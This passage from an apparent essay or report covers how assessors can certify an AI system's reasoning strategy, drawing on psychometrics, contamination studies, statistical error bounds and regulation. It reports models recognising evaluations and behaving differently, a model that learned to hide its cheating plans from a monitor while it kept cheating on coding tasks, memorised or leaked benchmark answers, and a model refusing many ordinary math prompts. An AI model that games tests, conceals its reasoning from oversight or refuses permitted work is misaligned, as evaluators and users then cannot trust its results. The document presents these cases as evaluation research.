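Another objection is that looking inside a network takes a lot of work. Nanda and colleagues say that their analysis of a one-layer network took significant manual effort and that their measures apply only to small networks on one task. Nanda has since changed his approach, and he explains in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team now concentrates on safety problems in current models where researchers can test whether a method helps.

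Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its internal activations into readable text. An assessor could use such translations to propose how the network solves a task much faster than by examining neurons one at a time. However, the translations are a model's output and could be wrong, so the assessor would still have to change the relevant activations and check how the answers change.

Even when an analysis takes little effort, it covers only the problems examined. An explanation of how a model adds doesn't show how it reads a contract, and a model may use different methods for the same kind of task. The analysis of 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku covers one problem in detail. An assessor would have to repeat it on a sample of problems and report how often the same mechanism appeared, as with written explanations.

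A partial explanation can still be worth the effort if it shows the assessor where to test. Quirke and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, worked out how a one-layer transformer adds numbers by processing the digits in separate, parallel streams. Their analysis identified a rare kind of problem on which the network had high error, and explained why. A random test might include few or no such problems, but an assessor who knows about the weakness can write as many as certification requires.

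## Checking which assumptions about students hold for a neural network

Educational researchers developed the Q-matrix, the DINA model and the think-aloud interview to study people. An assessor who applies these methods to a neural network also makes seven assumptions about the test-taker. Several of these assumptions often fail for networks, but the assessor can check each one and usually work around those that fail.

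### Test-takers are independent members of a population

When researchers estimate slip and guess rates, they treat each solver as independent evidence. This is roughly right for pupils. But *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner et al., 2026) points out that many of the roughly 4,500 models on one public leaderboard descend from very few pretrained models. Models with the same parent share most of their training, so they are likely to miss the same items.

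If $n$ solvers come in families of $m$, and the results of two members of a family have a correlation of $\rho$, they carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent solvers. For example, 2,000 models from 20 families of 100, with a correlation of 0.3, are worth about 65 independent models. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports a similar calculation for 8,830 responses by Gemini models to 350 prompts. Because the prompts recurred, the responses were worth only about 1,716 independent ones, and the margins of error should have been 2.3 times wider. The calculation did not allow for the fact that the eight Gemini variants are related to each other.

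Differences in the size of model families also bias the estimates. If developers publish 500 versions of one base model, the weaknesses particular to that base model will look common among all models.

Developers often say which base model they started from. If they don't, an assessor can compare the models' weights when these are public. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes statistical tests that reliably distinguished related from unrelated pairs among 21 models from six family trees. The assessor can then keep one model per family or give each family equal weight. When only a few families remain, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends treating the results as a description of the models tested. Such a description is enough to certify one named system, as long as the system's slip and guess rates don't depend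 on unrelated models.

### The solver uses the skills people use

A Q-matrix column for a skill such as borrowing describes a solver's strategy only if the solver uses that skill. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by parallel paths instead of the schoolbook method, so a column for carrying would describe a skill that a pupil needs for this sum but the model did not use.

Researchers who study tests check for this problem by looking for *measurement invariance*. A test has this property if solvers with the same level of skill have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. In the DINA model, this means that an item's slip and guess rates should be the same for people and networks. Suppose people and networks are equally good at subtraction overall, but people slip mainly on problems with zeros and networks slip mainly on problems with long numbers. A column for borrowing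 across a zero would then help explain the people's errors but not the networks'.

Personality tests have failed a check of this kind for language models. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, cite two studies of which test questions tend to get similar answers. In the models' answers, the questions fell into arbitrary groups that did not match the groups found in people's answers.

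The skills behind a score can also differ between models. Sühr and colleagues note that MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, has 1,763 law questions and only 303 chemistry questions. Extra training in law could raise a model's overall score considerably without improving its general ability.

If the human skills don't fit, the assessor can build new rows from the network's method, using its written steps and internal computation. Alternatively, the assessor can define the attribute by the type of problem, such as "subtractions that require borrowing". A certificate would then cover the system's results on those problems but not its strategy.

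### A solver uses one strategy at a time

The mixture models described earlier assign each solver to one strategy for the whole test. But children often switch between methods, as Siegler found when he asked them how they had done each addition. Language models can even change strategy when given the same item again, as the models tested on ConceptARC did when they produced different rules on repeated runs.

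A system that mixes strategies can pass a short test. Suppose a sound strategy gets 90 percent of separating items right and a shortcut gets 10 percent. A system that uses the sound strategy on 70 percent of these items and the shortcut on the rest will get $0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.1=0.66$ of them right. It has a 29 percent chance of getting three out of three, compared with 73 percent for a system that always uses the sound strategy. Three right answers almost rule out a system that always takes the shortcut, but they favour the consistent system over the mixed one by only about 2.5 to 1.

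The assessor should therefore use many separating items and run each one several times. If the failures occur mostly on one type of task, the assessor can exclude that type from the certificate. If the system fails an item on some runs but not others, the assessor can only report a failure rate.

### Answers are independent once skills are known

If a system's answers are independent given its skills, the assessor can multiply their probabilities. This assumption fails when test items have leaked into the training data, because a system that has memorised the test gets those items right whatever its skills. With a slip rate of 10 percent, a skilled system would get ten out of ten only 35 percent of the time. A perfect score on ten leaked items is therefore better evidence of memorisation than of skill.

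With enough solvers, an assessor can check the assumption using Yen's Q3 statistic. For each answer, the assessor subtracts the predicted chance of success from the actual result (1 for success, 0 for failure). If these differences correlate strongly between two items, the items share something the model leaves out. *The Course Difficulty Analysis Cookbook* (2025) applied this check to university results, treating each course as an item, and found few violations in its real data.

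A leak can also show up in a single model's output. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes an experiment on four base models, which had not yet had their final training as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it continue past the answer. Some models wrote out other questions and answers from the same test that were not in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96 percent of the programming problems in HumanEval and 85 percent of the questions in OpenBookQA. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9 percent of the HumanEval problems and none of the OpenBookQA questions. When the researchers marked every reproduced item wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first of the four models to last.

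That penalty may be too severe, since ERNIE might have solved some of the problems without relying on memorized answers. But the researchers counted only exact matches of both question and answer, so they probably missed some leaks. HumanEval+ uses the same problems as HumanEval with different reference solutions, yet only 6 percent of its items counted as leaked for ERNIE.

Hidden grading rules can leak too. In the same study, on 14 percent of an agent benchmark's tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated requirements that appeared only in the hidden tests, compared with 2 percent for its predecessor. One task was to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach. When asked to list its instructions, the model included four vocal ranges that the hidden test checked but the task did not mention. A model could have learned typical vocal ranges from a textbook, so changing a task to contradict the hidden rule is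 more informative. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that an earlier audit did this and the model kept following the old rule.

OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every leading model the company tested could reproduce the reference fix or exact problem details for some tasks in that programming benchmark. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Its *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* later revisited SWE-Bench Pro, on which pass rates had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. The scores alone can't show whether the rise reflects better programming, leaked tasks or both.

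Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, looked for leaked test items by comparing models' accuracy on original items and paraphrases. They first tried this on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test items. Those models scored 19 points higher on the original wording than on the paraphrases, after allowing for a clean model's gap. Models trained only on the legitimate practice set did no better on the original wording, but there were only two of them. The comparison failed to detect models trained on the paraphrases, but testing with newly written items did detect them.

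Among 47 public models, switching to paraphrases barely changed the ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.997. This is consistent with ERNIE's fall from first to last. Xiao and Cheng studied older models, such as Llama-3 and Qwen1.5, which seem to have benefited from leaks to a similar degree, whereas ERNIE had apparently memorised far more than its rivals. A stable ranking is little help for a certificate, because if leaks raise every model's score by ten points, the ranking stays the same but every stated error rate is wrong.

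The best remedy is to write new items. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that three leading models were much worse at guessing a hidden answer option for newly generated problems than for existing benchmarks. But new items aren't always enough. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out that a model may have read the source material behind a private test, or seen so many items with the same structure that it can skip the intended reasoning. An assessor who has to use public items can at least exclude those the system can recite.

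### A skill survives rewording

A Q-matrix treats two items with the same row as requiring the same skills, however they are worded. Three recent comparisons tested this by changing familiar problems. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) used school mathematics problems with the names or numbers changed. *Magenta* (2026) used paraphrases of the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated a test that changes the requirements or starting code of programming tasks.

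| Change | Model | Drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| New names or numbers, 1,000 school problems | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3 |
| Paraphrase, AIME 2026 | K2-Horizon-375B | 3.3 |
| Paraphrase, AIME 2026 | K2-Horizon-7B | 10.0 |
| New requirements or code, 89 programming tasks | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 13.3 |
| New requirements or code, 89 programming tasks | Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 15.8 |

The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the two K2-Horizon results amount to one and three problems. The programming results are harder to dismiss, but those changes altered the tasks themselves and may have made some of them harder. Simple rewording seems to lower these models' scores only a little, while a small change in what the task requires can lower them much more.

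In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) disguised AIME problems, for example by reversing the word order, and told the models how to undo the disguise. Leading models mostly handled the change well, except that Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the prompts. Among models with public weights, average accuracy fell by as much as 54 percent. A model that knows the mathematics could still fail in these ways, because unscrambling text is a separate skill and a refusal is not a mathematical mistake. An assessor could give unscrambling its own column in the Q-matrix.

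Sensitivity to wording can also be a sign of leakage. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that rewording MMLU questions lowered accuracy most in the subjects with the most leaked material. Of the six models tested, DeepSeek-R1 was the exception, and its accuracy hardly changed.

But a paraphrase may be harder for everyone. Xiao and Cheng found that even clean models scored about 21 points lower on paraphrases of HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a passage. The assessor therefore needs results from people or a clean model for comparison. *Benchmark Contamination* recommends choosing the changes before scoring and reporting results on both versions. If a large drop remains after these checks, the certificate should cover only the kinds of wording on which the system succeeded.

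### Mastery is all or nothing

In the DINA model, a solver either has an attribute or lacks it. If a network were like this, its success rate on each item that requires only that attribute would be near either $1-s$ or $g$. An assessor can check this for addition by varying, say, the length of the numbers and running each item many times. If accuracy falls from 95 percent on three-digit sums to 70 percent on six-digit sums and 40 percent on nine-digit sums, no clear line separates having the attribute from lacking it.

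Golikov and colleagues found another kind of gradual decline when they put several unrelated competition problems in one prompt and scored only the last. The open-weight models became less accurate on it as the number of earlier problems grew. A single 1 in a mastery profile would not show how much other work the model could do beforehand without losing accuracy.

Other cognitive diagnosis models don't necessarily solve this. Liu and colleagues list several alternatives to DINA, including DINO, in which any one of an item's attributes is enough. DINO changes how attributes combine, but each is still either present or absent. To represent a skill that comes in degrees, the assessor can use the Rasch model, as Xiao and Cheng did:

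$$P(\text{right})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the solver's ability and $b$ is the item's difficulty. When they are equal, the chance of success is 50 percent, and when ability is two units higher, it is 88 percent. For a certificate, it may be simpler to divide the skill into ranges and certify only those where the system is reliable, such as sums of up to four digits.

### The solver behaves the same outside the test

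Students know when they are taking a test, and assessors usually assume that this makes them try harder. Many language models can work out that they are being tested without being told. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether it came from a test. The chance that a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one ranged from 76 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Guessing would give 50 percent. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each did better than their predecessors.

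These figures measure what models can recognise when asked, not how often they do so unprompted or act differently as a result. The figures also depend on the choice of transcripts. In a separate experiment on real conversations, the identity of the model that wrote the replies accounted for 11 percent of the variation in ratings.

An assessor can check whether recognising a test changes a system's strategy by giving it the same kinds of task in a test format and as part of ordinary work, then comparing its answers and work records. This is harder for dangerous tasks. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that a model could reasonably suspect a test whenever it faces a high-stakes situation that rarely occurs in real use. An assessor with access to the model's internals can also alter the activations associated with recognising a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite studies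 in which this changed models' behaviour on safety tests.

If the behaviour differs, *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) recommends limiting the claim to what holds despite the difference. Training the system to do better on the test may not help. The same paper describes training by OpenAI that reduced covert misbehaviour but also made models more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may have come from the models recognising the test.

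### Where networks are easier to examine than students

People who take a test twice can remember items from the first time. Jung and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their study, where 150 human participants answered the original and reworded questions in one session. A network retains nothing from one run to the next unless the software around it stores earlier conversations, so an assessor can give it the same item a thousand times. That shows how much its answers vary on that item, but it doesn't replace testing a thousand different items. Templates and automatic generators can supply those, and a network doesn't get tired answering them.

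An assessor can also copy a network and train the copies differently, as the researchers who supplied Xiao and Cheng's test models did. For example, they could train one copy to use a known shortcut and another to use a sound method, then check whether the planned test distinguishes them. Sühr and colleagues suggest making comparisons fairer by first training different models on the same practice material. Researchers can change one part of a network while keeping the rest fixed, which they can't do with a child's strategy for subtraction.

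An assessor with less access to a system has fewer of these advantages. A buyer who can use a system only through its developer's website can rerun it but can't alter it. The buyer may not know whether the developer has updated the system or kept the test items for training.

### The dispute over human tests

Researchers disagree about whether to give AI systems human tests at all. Sühr and colleagues, who first published their position in July 2025, argue that researchers should stop because a psychological test is calibrated for a particular population. Using one on a language model is like putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, which may produce a number even though the robot has no pulse.

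Sühr and colleagues also argue that human-like scores are too easy to get. People's average scores on personality questionnaires tend to be near the middle of the scale. Because some questions are scored in reverse, a model that gives the same answer to every question can score near the middle too. They also warn that results on human exams may lead people to trust a system with work it can't do. They mention three lawyers whom a US judge sanctioned for citing cases that an AI system had invented. This example shows that misplaced trust can do harm, but it doesn't show that exam results led the lawyers to trust the system.

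*From Prompts to Constructs*, first posted in June 2025, takes a less restrictive position. It asks for new evidence from all five sources in the testing standards, including response processes, for each new kind of test-taker. The amount of evidence needed depends on the claim. Accuracy and stable results may be enough for a model that sorts texts, but a claim that a model reasons as people do also requires evidence about its internal processes. Sühr and colleagues accept that validation could justify some uses of human tests. The main disagreement is over whether to start by defining traits specific to AI systems, as Sühr and colleagues would, or by looking for computational counterparts of human traits, as *From Prompts to Constructs* recommends.

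Jung and colleagues gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. For most models, rewording a question changed the answers no more than it did for people. Reversing the order of the answer options had a much larger effect. After the reversal, Qwen 2.5 7B kept its original answer on the sexism test only 19 percent of the time. Scores on the different questionnaires were related as psychologists would expect, but they did not predict behaviour. Models with lower sexism scores tended to write reference letters with more gender stereotypes. Jung and colleagues concluded that human tests can't be used on language models without adaptation.

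In *AI Psychometrics*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave a 13-question survey about Amazon product recommendations to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3, 500 times each, and compared the results with those of 248 people. The models generally met the study's criteria for validity, most of which concern whether answers to related questions correlate. But the procedure encouraged consistency, because the researchers filled in the first answer at random and showed the model all the earlier answers before each new question. A 6 out of 7 for one question about usefulness could therefore lead the model to give a similar answer to the next.

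The survey results also differed from people's in which factor had the stronger effect on the intention to buy. Among people it was ease of use, with a coefficient of 0.65 compared with 0.22 for perceived usefulness. In all four models it was usefulness, and the coefficient for ease of use was only 0.11 to 0.30. Li, Lin and colleagues counted the models as agreeing with people because both factors predicted the intention to buy.

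Both studies found that models give related answers to related questions. This may be partly because models are familiar with the questionnaires. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) reports that models could recall questions from four common questionnaires, understood how they were scored, and could adjust their answers to reach a target score. Only Jung and colleagues compared scores with behaviour in separate tasks, and the tests failed that comparison. Their evidence is limited because they used one task for each trait and compared only 16 models, many from the same families.

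The objections to using human tests on AI systems are stronger for attitudes than for skills. The answer to 403 − 125 is 278 whoever takes the test, and Siegler's balance problems can show whether a network adds or multiplies weight and distance, as they can for a child, so an assessor can reuse such items. But pupils' slip rates and the list of rules children use were drawn from children, and an assessor can't assume that either applies to the system.

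## Making the decision and writing the certificate

After testing, an assessor may have a score on ordinary tasks, results on separating items, explanations or work logs, and perhaps an analysis of the network. This evidence can conflict, but the assessor still has to certify the system or refuse.

### One pass mark or two

The assessor can set separate pass marks for answers and strategy and require the system to reach both, or combine everything into a single estimate.

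The crudest way to pool the marks is a weighted average. If answers get 70 percent of the weight and strategy 30 percent, a system that gets every answer right but uses an acceptable strategy on only half the tasks scores 85 percent, which would have been enough to pass at Benny's school. With separate marks, good answers can't make up for a bad method, and the developer can see which of the two to repair. But each added requirement also causes some sound systems to fail. A sound system with a 95 percent chance of meeting each of five independent requirements will meet all five only 77 percent of the time.

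Bayes' rule combines evidence better than an average does because it weights each result by how well it distinguishes the rival strategies. This weighting is how three separating items could raise the probability of mastery from 44 to 99.8 percent in the earlier example. Bayes' rule also lets several weak pieces of evidence add up, whereas a series of pass/fail tests would count each near miss as a failure.

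Counting the same evidence twice can make a certifier overconfident. Suppose 80 percent of explanations from sound systems look right, compared with 20 percent from systems that use a shortcut. One explanation that looks right then multiplies the odds of a sound strategy by 4. Three independent ones multiply the odds by 64, which raises a probability of 50 percent to 98 percent. But if the system writes much the same plausible account whatever it did, three explanations provide little more evidence than one, and the probability is nearer 80 percent.

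Separate pass marks for accuracy and strategy seem best. A certificate contains two claims, that the system is accurate enough and that its method is acceptable, and evidence for one can't replace evidence for the other. Logs, causal tests and test items that distinguish one strategy from another all bear on the second claim, so the assessor should combine their results when judging strategy and allow for any overlap.

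### How human examiners mark procedure

Driving examiners already mark method and result separately, so a learner who arrives safely without ever checking the mirrors can still fail. In Great Britain, a learner fails for a single serious or dangerous fault, however well they drive otherwise, or for more than 15 minor ones.

A driving test result isn't very repeatable. Baughan and Simpson reported in 1999 that only 64 percent of British learners who took the test twice within a short time got the same result both times. With a pass rate near one half, chance alone would produce about 50 percent agreement. Traffic, routes and the learner's own driving all vary between tests.

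Medical schools use the *objective structured clinical examination*, which Ronald Harden and colleagues introduced in 1975. Candidates do a short task at each of a series of stations, such as examining an actor who plays a patient, while an examiner marks what they do. In 2011 Michael Brannick and colleagues combined published figures on the reliability of these exams, on a scale where 0 is pure noise and 1 is perfect consistency. Reliability averaged 0.78 across the items within a station but 0.66 across stations. A candidate who takes a good history from one patient may do badly with the next. An exam with a reliability of 0.66 needs about twice as many stations to reach 0.8, a common target when the stakes are high, according to the standard formula for lengthening a test. This is a reason to check an AI system's strategy on many kinds of task rather than study a few solutions in great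 detail.

Checklists can also underrate experts. Brian Hodges and colleagues found in 1999 that experienced doctors scored lower on them than trainees did, although examiners' overall ratings favoured the experienced doctors. The experienced doctors probably scored lower because experts skip questions they don't need. An assessor who marks an AI system against the textbook steps would similarly underrate a sound but unfamiliar method, so the marking scheme should list the strategies that fail as well as the steps of one that passes.

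### Setting the pass mark from the costs of error

Let $p$ be the probability, given all the evidence, that the system's strategy is acceptable. Let $C_w$ be the cost of a wrong certificate and $C_r$ the cost of a wrong refusal. Certifying has an expected cost of $(1-p)C_w$, and refusing has an expected cost of $p\,C_r$. Certifying is cheaper when

$$p>\frac{C_w}{C_w+C_r}.$$

If a wrong certificate is 19 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the pass mark is 19/20, or 95 percent. If it is 4 times as bad, the pass mark is 80 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, the pass mark is 99 percent. A tool that suggests titles for photographs and one that checks drug doses should therefore have different pass marks, even if the assessor tests them in the same way.

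A wrong refusal mostly hurts the developer, while a wrong certificate often hurts users and bystanders. A developer would therefore have reason to give wrong certificates little weight relative to wrong refusals, so a regulator or buyer should set the ratio between the two before anyone sees the results.

The assessor can also postpone the decision and test further, which makes sense when more items are easy to get and $p$ is close to the threshold. But all the results have to count. A system that relies on a shortcut might have a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. If its developer can retry and discard the failures, the chance of a pass rises to 14 percent with three tries and 40 percent with ten.

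### How many clean solutions are enough

Suppose the assessor draws 300 tasks at random from those the certificate covers and runs the system once on each. Reviewers read the records and find no shortcut. If the system takes a shortcut on a share $r$ of the tasks, and reviewers catch every one, the chance of a clean sample is $(1-r)^{300}$. Setting this to 5 percent gives

$$r=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx0.0099.$$

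If the shortcut rate were above about 1 percent, reviewers would have found at least one shortcut more than 95 percent of the time. The assessor can therefore state with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 1 percent.

Reviewers miss some shortcuts. If they catch a share $d$ of them, they find shortcuts at a rate of $dr$, and the bound on $r$ rises to $0.0099/d$, which is 1.4 percent when $d=0.7$.

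| Solutions reviewed, no shortcut found | Bound if reviewers catch all (%) | Bound if they catch 70 percent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| 300 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 3,000 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

One shortcut among the 300 raises the two bounds to about 1.6 and 2.2 percent.

The 95 percent confidence level means that, over many assessments, bounds calculated this way would be right at least 95 percent of the time. It differs from the 95 percent pass mark, which applies to the probability that one particular system is sound. That probability also depends on what the assessor thought before the test.

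The assessor can measure the catch rate by planting solutions with known shortcuts among those under review. If reviewers find 35 of 50, the estimate is 70 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 58 percent, which would put the upper bound on shortcut use at 1.7 percent. The planted shortcuts have to be as hard to spot as real ones. A shortcut that leaves no trace in the record has a catch rate of zero, so 300 clean records put no limit on how often the system uses it.

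False alarms cause a different problem. At the 17 percent false-alarm rate of Ren and colleagues' panel, reviewers would flag about 51 of 300 clean solutions. Someone has to review all the flagged solutions again, and will sometimes clear one that did use a shortcut. The relevant catch rate is therefore that of the whole procedure, including the second review.

The 300 solutions must also be independent. If they come from thirty tasks run ten times each, with a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same task, they provide only as much information as about 55 independent solutions, and the bound for a clean sample rises from 1 percent to more than 5 percent.

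### Why the bounds go no further than the tasks and rivals tested

The shortcut rate on one type of task can be much higher than the bound on the average rate. Suppose invoices in a foreign currency make up 5 percent of an accounting system's work. A random sample of 300 would contain about 15 of them. Even if the system takes no shortcuts on those 15, its shortcut rate on foreign invoices could be as high as 18 percent, while the bound for all invoices is 1 percent. A buyer who handles only foreign invoices needs a separate sample of them. For tasks outside the covered set, such as handwritten invoices, the sample gives no bound.

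The possibility of an unlisted shortcut similarly lowers the probability of soundness. The 99.8 percent figure came from comparing one sound strategy with one shortcut. Suppose that, before the test, the assessor had also given a 10 percent chance to some unlisted shortcut that would do as well on those items as the sound strategy, and had split the other 90 percent evenly between the original two. The same answers would then give the sound strategy a probability of about 82 percent, well short of a 95 percent pass mark. More items of the same kind wouldn't help, so the assessor would have to look for the unlisted shortcut in logs or inside the network, or write new kinds of item on which it might fail.

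Nobody can calculate the exact chance of an unlisted rival, but an assessor can estimate it and show how the decision changes if the estimate is doubled. A certificate is a poor one if it is justified only when that chance is zero.

### When developers train against the check

Once a strategy check decides whether a product can be sold, developers have a reason to train systems to pass it. If the check scores explanations, training can improve the explanations without changing the method. OpenAI researchers reported this effect in 2025. Their check detected a model's written plans to cheat on programming tasks, but when they used it in training to penalise those plans, the model learned to leave them out while often continuing to cheat.

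To keep the check out of training, the assessor withholds the separating items, the reviewers' marking guide and the individual verdicts, and tells the developer only the result and the general type of failure. The developer also agrees not to reward the system for explanations that resemble the ones the assessor accepts. The assessor can verify this from training records, but a buyer without access to them has to take the developer's promise on trust.

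Choosing among versions can have the same effect without any training. If a developer has 20 versions that all rely on a shortcut, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly passing the check, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will pass. The assessor should therefore test one version that the developer has named in advance.

Developers still need a way to repair a bad method. They can train the system on tasks where the shortcut gives the wrong answer and reward only right answers, so that using the shortcut earns no reward. This may remove the shortcut, or it may only teach the system to recognise tasks of that kind. To find out which, the assessor can test the system on a second family of separating items that the developer has never seen, built around the same shortcut but different in appearance.

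Keeping a test secret prevents outsiders from criticising it. Publishing the items after each round and writing new ones for the next lets critics examine the used items without revealing the next test to developers.

### What the certificate must state

The certificate should state exactly which system the assessor tested, on which tasks, and how the result could be wrong. Calling the system "the model" is too vague, since the same network may solve a task differently with a calculator, a longer reasoning budget or new instructions. The certificate should also list the number of attempts and any evidence the assessor did not collect.

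The specimen below describes an invented system that checks whether invoice totals are correct. Most are, so a system that trusted the printed total would score well on ordinary invoices.

| Entry | Specimen |
|---|---|
| System | InvoiceCheck 2.3, with the model version and a digital fingerprint of the weights and instructions |
| Tools and settings | File reader and calculator; no web access; no memory between invoices; medium reasoning budget |
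| Tasks covered | Deciding whether the total on a typed, single-currency invoice of up to 40 lines matches its lines and tax |
| Acceptable strategy | Reads every line and adds the amounts, in any order |
| Strategies ruled out | Trusting the printed total; comparing with the supplier's last invoice; adding only the first page |
| Evidence on ordinary tasks | 300 invoices drawn at random from the buyer's files, one run each: 297 right answers, no shortcut found in the logs |
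| Evidence on separating items | 120 new invoices, 40 for each rival strategy, unseen by the developer: 118 right, and neither error matched a rival |
| Evidence not collected | No examination of the network |
| Error bounds, 95 percent confidence | Wrong answers below 2.6 percent; shortcuts below 1.4 percent, if reviewers catch 70 percent of them |
| Pass marks | Wrong answers below 3 percent; at least 95 percent probability of an acceptable strategy, allowing for unlisted rivals |
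| Attempts | One |
| Void if | The developer changes the model, instructions or tools; the buyer's invoices change in kind; test items enter training; someone finds an unlisted shortcut; or 12 months pass |

The assessor relies heavily on the logs here because they record whether the system opened every page and which numbers it sent to the calculator. If a system did the sums without tools, the assessor would have only the system's own account of them and would have to rely more on the separating invoices.

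The certificate has an expiry date in case something changes and nobody notices. Some commercial schemes retest more often. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a new joint offering from two assurance bodies that combines an established type of controls audit with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

### What present rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires a *conformity assessment* before a provider can sell an AI system for a high-risk use, such as screening job applicants. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the provider does the assessment itself. Outside bodies assess some biometric systems, as well as products that already need outside approval, such as medical devices.

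As published in 2024, the Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", and the provider must declare the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. The Act's closest reference to strategy is in its list of technical documents, which must describe "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". A provider could apparently meet this requirement by explaining how it designed and trained the network, which would reveal little about the method the network learned. Robustness tests may happen to expose a shortcut, but the Act doesn't require anyone to name the rival strategies and test for them. It requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, a provision similar to the specimen's voiding events.

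These duties are not yet in force for high-risk systems. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that an amending regulation postponed the main deadline for the listed uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, but left the duties on risk management, data and human oversight unchanged. Another group of high-risk systems has until August 2028. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), a critic of the Act's demands on high-risk systems, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that Brussels has only given itself more time.

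European aviation guidance covers how a system works in more detail. In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. The agency asks developers to define the conditions in which the system will operate, manage the training data, and show "sufficient generalisation and robustness". It also asks for explanations of how the system produces its results, for the crew who use it and for the engineers who develop it or investigate an accident.

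An applicant who followed this guidance would collect much of what a strategy certificate needs. The defined operating conditions correspond to the tasks the certificate covers, and the explanations for engineers could reveal a shortcut. But an applicant could follow the guidance without listing rival strategies, showing that tests would distinguish them, or bounding how often the system uses a bad one. The guidance also isn't legally binding.

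In the United States, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on the most capable models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and a board committee.

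On 3 December the companies promised to set up internal safety teams and to "hire an external auditor" by the end of the year (White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). They also promised minimum standards for the controls by 31 January 2027. One purpose of the controls is to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This limits how a model may reach an answer, but a model could comply and still answer every question by a shortcut. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

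So none of the three requires evidence of a system's strategy. The accord also leaves open who may audit. Desai, whose firm sells such assessments, objects that it doesn't define how qualified or independent an auditor must be. She wants reports to state their scope, limits and main findings, so that readers don't mistake a narrow review for a general endorsement.

An auditor could still look at strategy, depending on the kind of review the company orders. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes assessments that check whether a developer's own tests support its conclusions from those that examine its safety claims by different methods. If a developer has never tested for shortcuts, an auditor who only checks its work will find no evidence about strategy to review, but one who is free to choose other methods could write separating items and sample the logs.
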